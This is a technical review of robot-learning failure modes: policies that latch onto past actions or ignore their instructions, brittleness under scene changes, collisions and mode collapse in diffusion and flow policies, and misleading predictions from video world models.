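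*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) offers a more favourable result. It traces the failures to a mismatch between the condition and what the user wants, as when a user who wants a high average asks for a rare maximum. When the two match, imitating successful attempts improves a policy, though conservatively. For example, suppose a robot uses a careful grasp that succeeds 90% of the time and a risky one that succeeds 50% of the time, each in half of its attempts. Its overall success rate is 70%. If we keep only the successes, 64% of them show the careful grasp, and a policy cloned from them would succeed about 76% of the time, still short of the careful grasp's 90%. If the two grasps were almost equally reliable, filtering would hardly change how often each appears.

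### Copying the previous action

A policy can also rely on the wrong input when the right one is available. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) compares two driving policies with the same network design. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. The first policy learns to brake only when the light is already on, so it imitates the driver worse than the second policy, which has less information.

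This happens because the light reveals the driver's previous action, and drivers usually continue what they are doing. Suppose a camera records ten images per second and the driver brakes for two seconds out of every 20. The driver's action then changes only twice in every 200 images, so a policy that copies the previous action is right on 99% of the recorded images. On the road, it starts with the brake off and never brakes. The 1% of images it got wrong include every moment when the driver began to brake.

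The average error on recorded data hides the most important failures. The errors also compound. Once the policy fails to brake, the brake light stays off, and every later image again gives the policy a cue not to brake.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls this the "latching problem" and discusses it together with self-delusion. In both cases, past actions in the recordings reflect what the expert knew, but the policy's own past actions do not. Ortega and colleagues nevertheless distinguish self-delusion from confounding in the recorded data, and the distinction matters in practice. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that the braking error comes from limited data, not causal confusion. That seems right if the camera shows the pedestrian who made the driver brake. When braking begins, the brake light is still off,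 so a policy can predict the action correctly only from the road. It could learn to do this if the data contained enough such moments. In the example of the two closed boxes, however, the model could not learn where the prize is from any number of recordings.

Masking the light solves the problem in the driving example because the light carries no useful information. Removing everything that reveals past actions would also remove useful information, since a policy may need several images to tell whether the car ahead is slowing down. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* instead proposes using interventions to find out which inputs the expert's actions depended on.

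### Ignoring the instruction

VLA models act on camera images and a written instruction, and the instruction is often the input they neglect. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy trained with every instruction removed to one that received them, using the simulated LIBERO tasks, which come in four test sets.

| LIBERO test set | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
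|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three sets, each scene belongs to one task, so the picture is enough to identify it. In the Goal set, several tasks share a scene. A bowl may have to go into the drawer or onto the stove, and only the instruction specifies which.

Lian and colleagues explain this with conditional mutual information, which measures how much an action $a$ reveals about the instruction $\ell$ when the image $v$ is already known:

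$$I(a; \ell \mid v) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a).$$

The entropy $H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once we have seen the image. The uncertainty that remains once we also know the action can't be negative, so the action can reveal at most $H(\ell \mid v)$ about the instruction. If every picture of a closed cabinet comes with "open the cabinet", $H(\ell \mid v)$ is zero. The instruction then doesn't help predict the action, and ordinary training doesn't reward the policy for using it. If four instructions are equally common in the same scene, the uncertainty is two bits.

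The experiment shows that a policy can do well on three of the four sets without instructions. It does not show that a policy ignores instructions when it has them, and the 97.4% on the Goal set suggests that the full policy used them there. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by giving blank instructions to policies that had trained with real ones. On the Object set, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a seven-billion-parameter policy, hardly changed. They report a large drop only on the Long set. The lack of a large drop on the Goal set is hard to reconcile with Lian and colleagues' result there, because a policy with no instruction cannot determine which of several tasks to perform.

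In a task where the target had always been the alphabet soup, the researchers then asked for the tomato sauce, which was in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues' simulated arm reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there. Such a robot can appear to follow instructions as long as people ask for the usual thing.

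Lian and colleagues also trained policies on recordings from real robots in varied scenes. The policy without instructions reached 0.13 on a standard measure of training error and the full policy reached 0.08, which they call comparable. In SimplerEnv, a simulator with different-looking scenes, the policy without instructions succeeded in almost none of its attempts, while the full policy succeeded in 55.2%. A fairly low training error is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned to use its instructions.

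### Training a policy to use its instruction

Their method, LangForce, trains one network in two ways at once. The network passes information to its action generator through 64 special tokens. In one version of the input, these tokens come before the instruction and can draw only on the image. In the other they come after it and can draw on both. Training then tries to increase

$$\log \pi(a \mid v, \ell) - \log p(a \mid v).$$

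The first term contains the probability of the action given the image and the instruction, and the second contains its probability given the image alone. By Bayes' rule, the difference is large when the instruction is easier to infer from the image and the action together than from the image alone. We can infer little about the instruction from a reach for the only bottle on the table, but a lot from a reach for the red bottle when there is also a green one.

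In SimplerEnv, LangForce raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%. The special tokens alone raised it to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the new training objective. On a real arm picking up vegetables, success rose from 59% to 81% over 120 attempts. With a single block in a colour absent from the training data, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts, its baseline in 2 and Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$ in 7. LangForce's advantage over $\pi_{0.5}$, a strong existing policy, was therefore small.

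Lian and colleagues also recommend recording more scenes in which several tasks are possible. That seems the more basic remedy, because a training objective can't recover a distinction that is missing from the recordings. But they note that collecting large amounts of robot data again would be expensive.

### Moving the camera or the arm

LIBERO-Plus also tests whether policies depend on scene details that should not matter. Fei and colleagues changed the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality and the arrangement of objects, one at a time. The table gives success rates for five of the ten policies they tested.

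| Policy | Original scenes | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Instruction reworded | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% | 92.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 80.0% |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 67.7% |

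Some of the changes were not modest, though the paper describes them that way. The camera could move to twice its usual distance or swing 15 degrees or more around the scene. But the objects and the task stayed the same, and a person steering the arm could probably still have completed it.

A camera on the wrist helps because it moves with the gripper and shows the object up close. With only the main camera's image replaced by a black frame, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. Their success rate fell almost to zero when both images were black.

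Fei and colleagues conclude that several policies had learned where the target object usually stands more than what it is. Moving the object caused a large drop in performance, so the small effect of adding other objects to the table is weak evidence that the policies recognised the target. Rewording the instruction also had little effect, which can be explained by the policies making little use of the instruction.

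More varied training data helped much more with a moved camera than with a new starting pose. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful runs with such changes and continued training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the robot started in a different pose. Dependence on the camera position thus seems to come largely from narrow training data. A new starting pose may be harder because it requires different movements, while moving the camera changes only the images the policy receives.

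### Tests of newer policies

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 policies, including $\pi_{0.5}$ and several others newer than those in LIBERO-Plus. Each policy attempted 270 unfamiliar scenarios 50 times each, without further training. The average success rate was 32.9% on scenarios with the same kinds of task, layout and instruction as LIBERO, and 7.2% on scenarios that went beyond them. SimpleVLA-RL, which has a reported score of 99.1% on LIBERO itself, scored 8.0% overall on the new test.

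The best policy by far was $\pi_{0.5}$, which scored 57.0% overall, with 64.1% on the familiar kinds of task and 45.5% on the others. It did better than all five larger policies, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that its more varied training data may be one reason. The test doesn't cover the newest commercial systems, such as Gemini Robotics 2, so its averages describe openly available policies.

Three groups of scenarios used the same layouts and differed only in their instructions, which in one group contained extra context or implied the task indirectly. On familiar kinds of task, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 71.3% of attempts in the group that tested visual recognition but in only 16.5% in the group with indirect instructions. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the rates were 71.3% and 67.0%, which shows that newer policies can be less prone to this weakness. The scores don't show whether OpenVLA-OFT misread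 the indirect instructions or performed a habitual task instead.

Xiao and colleagues also applied several disturbances at once. They scored each policy relative to its performance without any disturbance, which they set at 100. With small random errors in the robot's movements and a changed starting pose, the 12 policies averaged 16.5. With eight kinds of disturbance together, including occlusions and a different background, they averaged 2.9, and even $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 4.9. These figures exaggerate how much performance would drop in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the combinations that did the most damage to two of the policies.

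*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle et al., 2026) searches for difficult scenes even more deliberately. Its program places an object on a table, records whether the robot picks it up, and trains a simple classifier to predict which new arrangements will cause a failure. It then tries arrangements that the classifier marks as risky and that differ from earlier ones. For GR00T-N1.6, a policy from Nvidia, the success rate fell from 64.4% to 34.7% on a task the paper describes as simple. Failures evidently cluster in certain arrangements, and a test with randomly placed objects may include few of those arrangements. People can also redirect a policy's actions by deliberately altering its images or instructions.

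Xiao and colleagues used their results to choose new training data for $\pi_{0.5}$. They took scenarios in which all 12 policies had failed every time, made variations of most of them for training and kept the rest for testing. The policy's score rose by 72.4 points on the unfamiliar tasks and by 31.8 points under one combination of four disturbances. Training on LIBERO-Plus data, in which only one thing changes at a time, raised the score under that combination by 10.9 points. The gains from the new data are large, but the 72.4-point gain comes from only six test scenarios and the 31.8-point gain from 11. The new training data also contained the same kinds of disturbance as the test, so the experiment doesn't show how the policy would handle kinds it wasn't trained on.

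## When do diffusion and flow policies produce physically invalid actions?

A policy can use all the right information and still steer a robot into an obstacle. Suppose demonstrators drive a robot past a kitchen island, going left half the time and right the other half. Averaging their actions would send the robot into the island. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the common claim that diffusion and flow policies avoid this problem. However, Soh and Lim prove that the usual designs can't represent both routes without sometimes producing a collision. Experiments suggest that many trained policies keep to one route, for reasons the proof doesn't cover.

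### Invalid actions and failed plans

Soh and Lim judge each action against the true physical state $s$, not against what the camera shows. Their function $f_{\text{phys}}(s,a)$ equals 1 if carrying out action $a$ from state $s$ breaks no physical or environmental constraint, and 0 if it does. For an action chunk or a whole trajectory, it covers every moment along the way. If a policy turns random noise $z$ into an action $\pi(s,z)$, the probability of an *action hallucination* is

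$$H(s) = \Pr_z\left[f_{\text{phys}}(s,\pi(s,z)) = 0\right].$$

The broader category, *plan hallucination*, covers any sequence of actions that contains an invalid action or ends without reaching the goal.

### Why some noise leads into the obstacle

Flow policies and deterministic diffusion policies map noise to actions continuously, so a small enough change in the noise changes the action only slightly. Gaussian noise is also connected, meaning that we can move gradually between any two samples while passing only through other possible samples.

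Let $z_L$ be a noise sample that sends the robot left of the island and $z_R$ one that sends it right. As we move gradually from $z_L$ to $z_R$, the robot's route also changes gradually. A left route can't change gradually into a right one without crossing the island, so some noise sample in between must produce a collision. All samples close enough to that one also produce collisions, so a randomly drawn sample has a nonzero probability of causing a collision.

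The argument also applies to samplers that add fresh noise at each step, if we treat all the noise as one large input. It does not apply to a policy that chooses between discrete tokens, because such a policy can jump from one route to the other.

It also requires that no safe action lies between the two routes, which is often untrue of very short movements. While the island is still a metre away, the robot can safely move a centimetre left, right or straight ahead. Soh and Lim point out that the gap then reappears as a lack of progress, because going straight ahead is safe at first but leads to a dead end. The original problem returns with long chunks, since a chunk that covers the whole way past the island has to go left or right.

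### A lower bound on invalid actions

Soh and Lim also calculate how often such a policy must fail. Suppose there are $M$ safe modes at least $2W$ apart, each surrounded by a forbidden zone of width $W$. Let $L$ be the most that the action can change per unit of change in the noise, and $p_i$ the probability that the noise leads to mode $i$. Then

$$H \ge \sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_i)+\frac{W}{L}\right)-p_i\right]-q,$$

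where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The tail term $q$ is the probability of extreme noise, for which the limit $L$ may not hold.

The bound follows from the gradual change described above. If a noise sample leads to a safe route, changing it by less than $W/L$ changes the action by less than $W$, which is too little to reach another safe route. The set of noise samples for each route therefore has a border of width $W/L$ in which every sample leads to a forbidden action. A standard result about Gaussian distributions gives the smallest probability such a border can have.

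For example, if the action is the sideways position at which the robot passes an obstacle 10 centimetres wide, $W$ is 5 centimetres. If changing the noise by one unit moves this position by at most 50 centimetres, then $W/L = 0.1$. Suppose 46% of the noise sends the robot left and 46% sends it right. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.46)$ is about −0.1, adding 0.1 gives roughly zero, and $\Phi(0) = 0.5$. Each route therefore adds at least $0.5 - 0.46 = 0.04$ to the probability of a collision. If we ignore the tail term, the policy hits the obstacle at least 8% of the time.

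If the action could change ten times as steeply, the minimum rate for two equally likely routes would fall to about 0.8%. The theorem therefore rules out a rate of zero but not a very low one. Soh and Lim say that more data and better training don't remove the problem. That is correct for a continuous policy that covers both routes, but training could still reduce the rate by making the policy steeper.

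They tested the theory on an artificial two-dimensional action space where safe strips alternate with forbidden gaps. They trained small diffusion and flow models only on safe actions and drew a million samples from each. The share of invalid samples rose roughly in proportion to the number of strips the model covered. It also rose with $W/L$, as expected from the bound.

Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They divide the noise into zones, one for each mode, and prove that the boundary between the zones has zero probability in an ideal flow policy. But they assign every action to a mode, including actions that hit the obstacle, so the boundary has no thickness, unlike the obstacle. The proof covers only this boundary and does not show that the actions on either side are valid.

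### Choosing a route before the movement

A policy can lower its minimum rate of invalid actions by favouring one route. With the same obstacle and $W/L = 0.1$, the minimum collision rate is only 1.1% for a policy that goes left 97.1% of the time and right 1.8% of the time. If the policy drops the right-hand route, the theorem's minimum falls to zero. Losing a route this way is called *mode collapse*, and it leaves the robot without an alternative when something blocks the left-hand route.

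A discrete choice avoids the dilemma. A planner can first choose "left" or "right", so the continuous policy only has to produce movements for that route. Soh and Lim cite two systems built this way that outperformed earlier ones. They also note that success now depends on the planner's choice, and the planner may pick a blocked route.

MOSS, a method by Ma and colleagues, draws the starting noise from a different Gaussian distribution for each mode, so a user can select a route by selecting the distribution. A small network estimates how much the demonstrations differ at each point in the task. The distributions move apart where the routes divide and merge where the movements are the same. On three tasks with real robots, the policy used the requested mode in 84.2% of attempts on average, 43.3 percentage points more than a flow policy that received the mode as an extra input. However, each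 training demonstration needs a mode label, which is hard to assign when demonstrators solve a task in many overlapping ways.

### Do trained policies keep several routes?

In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The block started half a turn from the target, so pushing it clockwise or counterclockwise was equally good. The researchers mirrored half of every training batch to balance the two directions exactly. They trained ten diffusion policies from different random starts and ran each one 50 times.

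On average, a policy chose its preferred direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten policies never chose the other. Different policies preferred different directions, so the task did not favour either. The policies still covered about 95% of the target area, so the usual score would not reveal the collapse.

The diffusion method itself does not force a policy to choose one direction. An exact denoiser calculated from the recorded actions produced both directions about equally often with the same number of sampling steps. The researchers then gave the exact denoiser and the trained policies the same 256 noise samples and matched each output to the nearest recorded action chunk. The exact denoiser's outputs matched 174 different chunks, while a trained policy's outputs matched 2.6 on average.

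Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse to the random pairing of actions and noise in training. Robot actions consist of relatively few numbers, so clockwise and counterclockwise action chunks are hard to tell apart under heavy noise, and the best prediction lies near their average. As the noise decreases, the exact denoiser separates the two directions, but the trained networks hardly learned to do so. When the researchers moved a noisy input from one direction towards the other, the exact denoiser's prediction changed by 4.29 units and the trained network's by only 0.24. With such a weak response to the input, a small accidental preference for one direction can decide nearly every run.

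An overly smooth network can also produce images that fall between modes, but here almost all samples ended up in one mode. This collapse is consistent with Soh and Lim's bound, though the bound doesn't predict it. Under the bound, a policy can cover both routes with few invalid actions only if its output changes steeply with the noise. The training objective did not penalise invalid actions, so avoiding them doesn't explain why the policies dropped a route.

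To reduce the collapse, Zhang and colleagues pair each action chunk in a batch with a nearby noise sample instead of a random one. Similar actions then tend to come from the same region of the noise, and nobody has to label the modes. The table shows the results for the five tasks with two equally good options. The last two tasks used a real humanoid robot that could pick up an object with either hand.

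| Task | Runs with preferred option, random pairing | Runs with preferred option, matched pairing | Task score, random pairing | Task score, matched pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97.6% | 65.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack blocks | 96.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place bread | 95.6% | 66.7% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Fruit to plate | 100% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can to bin | 100% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

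The task score is the area covered for Push-T and the success rate for the other tasks. The lower scores on the real robot come from one trained policy per method and at most 20 attempts per task, so they could be due to chance. But overall success also fell in a simulated task with four options, from 86.7% to 73.3%. The new policies succeeded in only 40% of their attempts at the one option that the standard policies had never used. All the options were possible in every test, so the experiments don't show how much a recovered option would help when something blocks the preferred one.

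Pan and colleagues had already found signs of collapse in flow policies. In Push-T, they placed the robot where either way around the block was equally good, and every trajectory they sampled went around the same side. They also saw no separate clusters of actions in two other tasks, which is consistent with their finding that averaging 64 sampled actions hardly reduced success.

They suggest instead that the training data rarely contain two different actions for nearly the same observation. A policy can then learn to choose a route from small differences in the observation rather than from the noise. In a simulated kitchen where the demonstrators did the subtasks in various orders, policies trained by ordinary regression varied the order about as much as flow policies did. This explanation can't fully account for Zhang and colleagues' Push-T result, because they balanced the two directions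 in every batch and their exact denoiser recovered both from the recorded actions.

A policy that chooses which way to go around an obstacle based on the observation can still collide with it. If the policy goes left from one starting position and right from another, and its action changes continuously with the position, it may drive into the obstacle from a position in between. A test that starts the robot in only a few positions could easily miss this.

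*Frequency-Aware Flow Matching for Continuous and Consistent Robotic Action Generation* (2026) reports that ordinary diffusion and flow policies found several different routes through a set of obstacles, although their movements were jittery. The study counted a route if more than two successful runs used it, so a policy could be credited with several routes even if it took one far more often than the others.

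### Precise contact and repeated refinement

A policy can also produce invalid actions when there is only one mode, if that mode is very narrow. A robot that grasps a mug from the side can choose its gripper's height and angle of approach. Once those are chosen, the gripper's distance from the mug and its orientation have to be almost exactly right. Soh and Lim describe such a grasp with seven numbers, of which only two are free, so the valid actions form a thin two-dimensional sheet in a seven-dimensional space.

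Let $d$ be the number of dimensions of the action, $k$ the number of free dimensions and $\delta$ the tolerance. If $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability density that the policy gives to any action within the tolerance, then for small $\delta$

$$H \ge 1 - C\,\delta^{\,d-k}\,p_{\max},$$

where the constant $C$ depends on the shape of the sheet. For the mug, $d-k$ is 5, so halving the tolerance reduces the volume of valid actions by a factor of $2^5 = 32$. If the policy's density stays the same, the most that it can succeed also falls by a factor of 32.

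A policy can raise the probability density in a small region of actions by squeezing a large region of noise into it, or by sending many separate regions of noise to the same actions. An ideal flow policy can only squeeze, because it never sends two noise samples to the same action. A network that reduces a spread of one metre to one millimetre in a single step has to shrink distances by a factor of 1,000, which makes it hard to train. Ten steps that each halve distances shrink them by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

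The number of steps needed therefore grows slowly as tasks become more precise. If no step can shrink a distance by more than half, making the tolerance ten times tighter raises the minimum number of steps for the mug grasp by only about 2.4. A designer could also keep every action on the sheet by letting the policy choose only the height and the angle and having a program calculate the other five numbers.

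Policies that generate an action in one step lose this advantage. *High-Fidelity One-Step Generative Visuomotor Policy via Recursive Correction* (2026) warns that they can average different valid actions, and adds a training objective that pushes the flows for different actions apart.

Soh and Lim support their account of refinement by citing Pan and colleagues, who attribute flow policies' advantage on precise tasks to iterative computation. To isolate the cause, Pan and colleagues built a policy with only two steps. It first predicts an action by ordinary regression, then uses the same network to correct a slightly scaled-down version of that prediction. Training adds noise to the second step's input and compares both steps' outputs with the expert's action.

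This two-step policy roughly matched flow policies that used nine or ten steps. On the long tasks in LIBERO, it succeeded in 82.2% of attempts, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. A policy trained with noise but without the second step did no better than regression, and one with two steps but no noise did worse.

However, the two-step policy uses no noise when it runs, so it always produces the same action for the same observation. Soh and Lim's density bound doesn't apply to it because there is no noise distribution to compress. Their theory may explain why a policy that starts from noise needs several steps, but not why a second step improves a policy without noise.

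Pan and colleagues propose that in unfamiliar states, refinement keeps actions closer to what experts would do. When they disturbed the robot in a tool-hanging task, flow and two-step policies chose actions closer to those of experts in nearby states than regression did, although errors on ordinary validation data were similar. In Push-T, a flow policy steered into the block when it used few steps and went around it when it used more. They say they do not know why refinement has this effect.

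### How small failure rates add up

To analyse whole tasks, Soh and Lim ask at each step whether the goal can still be reached in the time that remains. Let $\gamma_t$ be the highest probability, over all states from which the goal is reachable in $t$ steps, that the policy's next action is valid and keeps it reachable. For a task with $T$ steps,

$$\Pr(\text{success}) \le \prod_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t.$$

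If this probability is 99% at every step, the chance of completing 100 steps is at most $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If it is 99.9%, the chance is at most about 90%.

The 99% includes imperfect actions that leave the goal reachable. If a robot misses a grasp but has time to try again, the miss doesn't count as a failure. Knocking the mug off the table does count, and so does a delay that uses up the remaining time. This bound depends only on whether the policy can still succeed, unlike the compounding-error bounds for behaviour cloning, which depend on how far the policy departs from an expert.

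Grouping commands into action chunks reduces the number of decisions a policy has to make. If it outputs ten chunks of ten commands and has a 99% chance of getting each chunk right, it can succeed at most about 90% of the time. But a whole chunk is harder to get right than a single command, and if the chance per chunk falls to 95%, the limit drops to about 60%. Soh and Lim therefore expect chunks of intermediate length to work best.

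### Sampling plans and checking them

A robot with enough computing power could generate many plans and carry out the first one that a checking program, or *verifier*, accepts. This works well with a perfect verifier, but real ones sometimes accept a bad plan.

Suppose a verifier accepts every valid plan and 1% of invalid ones, and each step of a plan has a 99% chance of being right. If $\rho$ is the share of generated plans that are valid, the share of accepted plans that are invalid is

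$$\frac{0.01(1-\rho)}{0.01(1-\rho)+\rho}.$$

| Steps in the plan | Valid plans generated | Average number of plans until one is accepted | Invalid share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 2.7 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 7 | 6.1% |
| 500 | 0.66% | 61 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 100 | 99.6% |

The verifier's error rate is the same in every row. Long plans fail more often because valid ones are so rare that most of the plans the verifier accepts are invalid.

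Soh and Lim's general bounds also limit how many plans a robot should try. If the verifier accepts an invalid plan with probability at most $\varepsilon$, a robot that tries up to $q$ plans has at most a $q\varepsilon$ chance of carrying out an invalid one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the robot can try five plans and keep that chance at or below 5%. But for a 500-step plan, it would need about 455 tries to guarantee at most a 5% chance of finding no acceptable plan, so these bounds cannot guarantee that both risks stay at or below 5%.

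A planner can do better if it uses the verifier's results to improve its next proposals. Soh and Lim prove that the number of tries can grow only in proportion to the length of the task if each round multiplies the share of valid plans by a constant factor and the verifier makes few enough mistakes. One way to improve the proposals is to check unfinished plans, because a collision at step 20 rules out every plan that begins with the same 20 steps.

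For example, the planner could divide the 500 steps into five parts and move on only when the verifier accepts the current part. If the verifier is as accurate for each part as it was for a whole plan, about 8% of the finished plans would be invalid, instead of 60%. The verifier would also have to check whether the robot can still finish the task after each part, which may be harder than detecting a collision.

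### Perception and feedback

For their main results, Soh and Lim assume that the policy receives all the relevant facts about the scene and that each action has a predictable effect. The theorems therefore describe errors that would remain even with perfect perception. Real policies work from camera images, so they can also make perception errors, such as missing a glass door or misjudging a distance.

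With feedback, a robot that carries out only the first part of each chunk may correct its route before it reaches the obstacle. A low-level controller with a touch sensor might also stop the arm at the first contact. The bounds for a single action don't account for anything the robot does afterwards. The bound for whole tasks includes the effect of new observations, but doesn't separate it from the other factors that affect the probability of staying on track.

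Soh and Lim's experiments use only small artificial data sets, so it is not known what share of real robots' collisions have the causes they describe. An unfamiliar scene can have a much larger effect than the 8% in the left-or-right example. *Coupled Guidance for Flow Matching* (2026) describes a flow policy that picked up a simulated cube and moved it to a target in 99.8% of attempts. When the researchers put an obstacle between them, success fell to about 21%, because the arm often hit the obstacle. They then used a map of distances to the nearest surface to steer the policy away from collisions during sampling. The best setting raised success to 81% without retraining.

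## What goes wrong when generated video is used to plan or test a robot's actions?

A *world model* predicts how a scene will change in response to an action. One that generates video lets a robot try out a movement before it touches anything, and lets a developer test a policy without a robot. Their decisions depend on the generated clip, so an error in it matters only if it leads to a worse decision. A sharp clip doesn't guarantee a successful action, and a robot may still choose the best available action from a blurred one.

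### Three uses of generated video

Suppose a robot has to lift the blue mug. A planner can use a world model to choose the movement:

1. A camera photographs the table, and a program proposes, say, 100 short movements.
2. The world model predicts what the camera would see after each movement.
3. A scoring rule compares each predicted picture with the goal, a mug in the air.
4. The robot carries out the movement with the best score, takes a new picture and starts again.

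A visual error becomes a wrong decision in step 3 if it gives a bad movement a better score than a good one.

A robot can also generate a video of the task first and derive its actions from it. The model receives the photograph and the instruction and generates a clip of an arm lifting the mug. An *inverse dynamics* network then estimates which movement leads from each frame to the next. No step compares alternatives, so an error in the clip can go straight into the robot's commands. If the clip shows the gripper closing two centimetres to the left of the mug and the mug rising anyway, the real gripper will miss the mug.

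World-action models combine both steps in one network. According to *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether the robot needs to generate the frames. *Fast-WAM* (2026) describes a model that learns from video but generates none while the robot is running. It performed about as well as leading methods and responded in 190 milliseconds, over four times faster than models that generate the future first. *GlanceWAM* (2026), however, reports that generating future frames improved results on simulated kitchen tasks by 7.8%. A model that generates no frames can't act on a bad one, although what it learned from video still affects its actions.

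To test a policy, a developer replaces the real scene with the world model. The policy receives a first image and outputs an action, the model generates the next image, and the policy responds to that. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) uses a vision-language model to judge the finished clips and takes the share marked successful as the policy's predicted success rate. A wrong frame can cause the policy to output an action it would not output in the real scene, and the vision-language model can count a failure as a success if the clip's ending is wrong. Either error can lead a developer to pick the worse of two policies or release one that isn't ready.

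### Which errors change the decision?

Let $u(a)$ be the real value of action $a$, such as its chance of success, and let $\hat u(a) = u(a) + e(a)$ be the value predicted from the video. A planner that compares a good action $g$ with a worse action $b$ makes the wrong choice if

$$e(b) - e(g) > u(g) - u(b).$$

Suppose one grasp succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%. If the predicted rates are both 15 points too high, the planner still picks the better grasp. But if the prediction is 10 points too low for the better grasp and 15 points too high for the other, the planner compares 70% with 75% and picks the worse one. Likewise, an error shared by two policies doesn't change their ranking, but it does matter if a developer requires, for example, a 90% success rate before release.

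For the mug, this leads to the following results:

| Error in the video | Choosing a grasp | Deriving the movement | Testing a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The background is blurred | No change if the score depends only on the mug | No change if the gripper's path is right | May change the policy's next action |
| The mug rises after a missed grasp | Reverses the choice if the bad grasp now scores higher | The real gripper closes on air | Counts a failure as a success |
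| All success rates are 15 points too high | No change | Does not apply | Same ranking, but a weak policy may pass a fixed threshold |

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) tested how well video quality predicts good decisions. The researchers trained small video diffusion models on robot tasks and measured the planner's *regret*, on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. In one case, a sharp clip showed a simulated arm's tip reaching its target, but the action actually missed. A model retrained with their method generated a blurred arm but led the planner to the best action.

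In a simulated block-pushing task, a standard measure of how closely a clip's pixels match the true outcome had almost no correlation with regret within any one model (about −0.03). Across models, decisions based on the 22% of clips with the best pixel match had higher average regret (0.49) than decisions based on the rest (0.26). The arm's tip and the block probably cover too few pixels for an error in their position to affect the measure much, as with the small ball in a training clip.

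Sometimes the choice of action doesn't affect whether a robot succeeds, so no prediction can change the result. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reset a simulated kitchen to 48 recorded states and tried 16 candidate actions from each, then had the same policy complete the task. In 42 states, either all candidates succeeded or all failed. Choosing at random gave a success rate of 68.9%, and choosing a successful candidate wherever one existed would have given 79.2%. Choosing by any of three practical scores, including the model's own estimate of success, gave only 66.7% to 68.8%. In the six states where the choice mattered, choosing by two of the scores never led to success, but random choice would have succeeded only about once. The experiment is therefore too small to show that the scores are worse than chance.

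### Scenes that ignore the commanded action

A planner can't choose well between actions if the predicted scene hardly depends on them. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, call this failure *action-marginalised hallucination*. The model continues the clip plausibly whatever the robot does, as an ordinary video generator would.

One group of researchers tests whether a video model ignores the actions it is given by feeding it actions from the wrong clips and measuring how much its prediction error rises. If the error rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored. Their own model's error rose by only 12% on ten tasks that were not in its training data. After further training that included 50 episodes of human play per task, the error with the wrong actions was 2.4 times the error with the right ones.

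If every training recording of a gripper around a mug continues with a lift, the video model can learn to predict the lift without using the action, much as a policy can learn to ignore its instruction. The generated video then shows the mug rising for every candidate action, so a planner's choice depends on small accidental differences between the videos. In a policy test, a policy that opens the gripper too early may look as good as one that holds on.

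Yuan and colleagues' model may have had a milder form of this problem. Its predicted images for different candidate actions differed by only 0.6% on average, but the actions themselves were also very similar. The researchers could not tell whether the images left out the important differences or the scoring failed to detect them.

### Failed grasps that appear to succeed

Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so world models are trained on few failed grasps. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle failure by altering the actions in successful demonstrations. The gripper might overshoot the object, hold it too weakly or let go too soon. They then ran each altered sequence in a simulator or on a real arm to check whether it really failed.

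Researchers tested Cosmos Policy, a world-action model that also predicts a value for how well an action will turn out. After ordinary further training, it gave 79.6% of 484 failing sequences a value above 0.5, their threshold for predicted success. The probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher value than a randomly chosen failure was 49.5%, no better than chance.

Training on the altered sequences, both failed and successful, reduced the 79.6% to 30.2% and raised the 49.5% to 74.3%. It also increased the share of successful sequences that the model labelled as failures from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, only 2.5% of failures had a value above 0.5, but this was because the model also predicted failure for 99.4% of the successes. A low rate of false successes is a good sign only if the model still labels real successes correctly.

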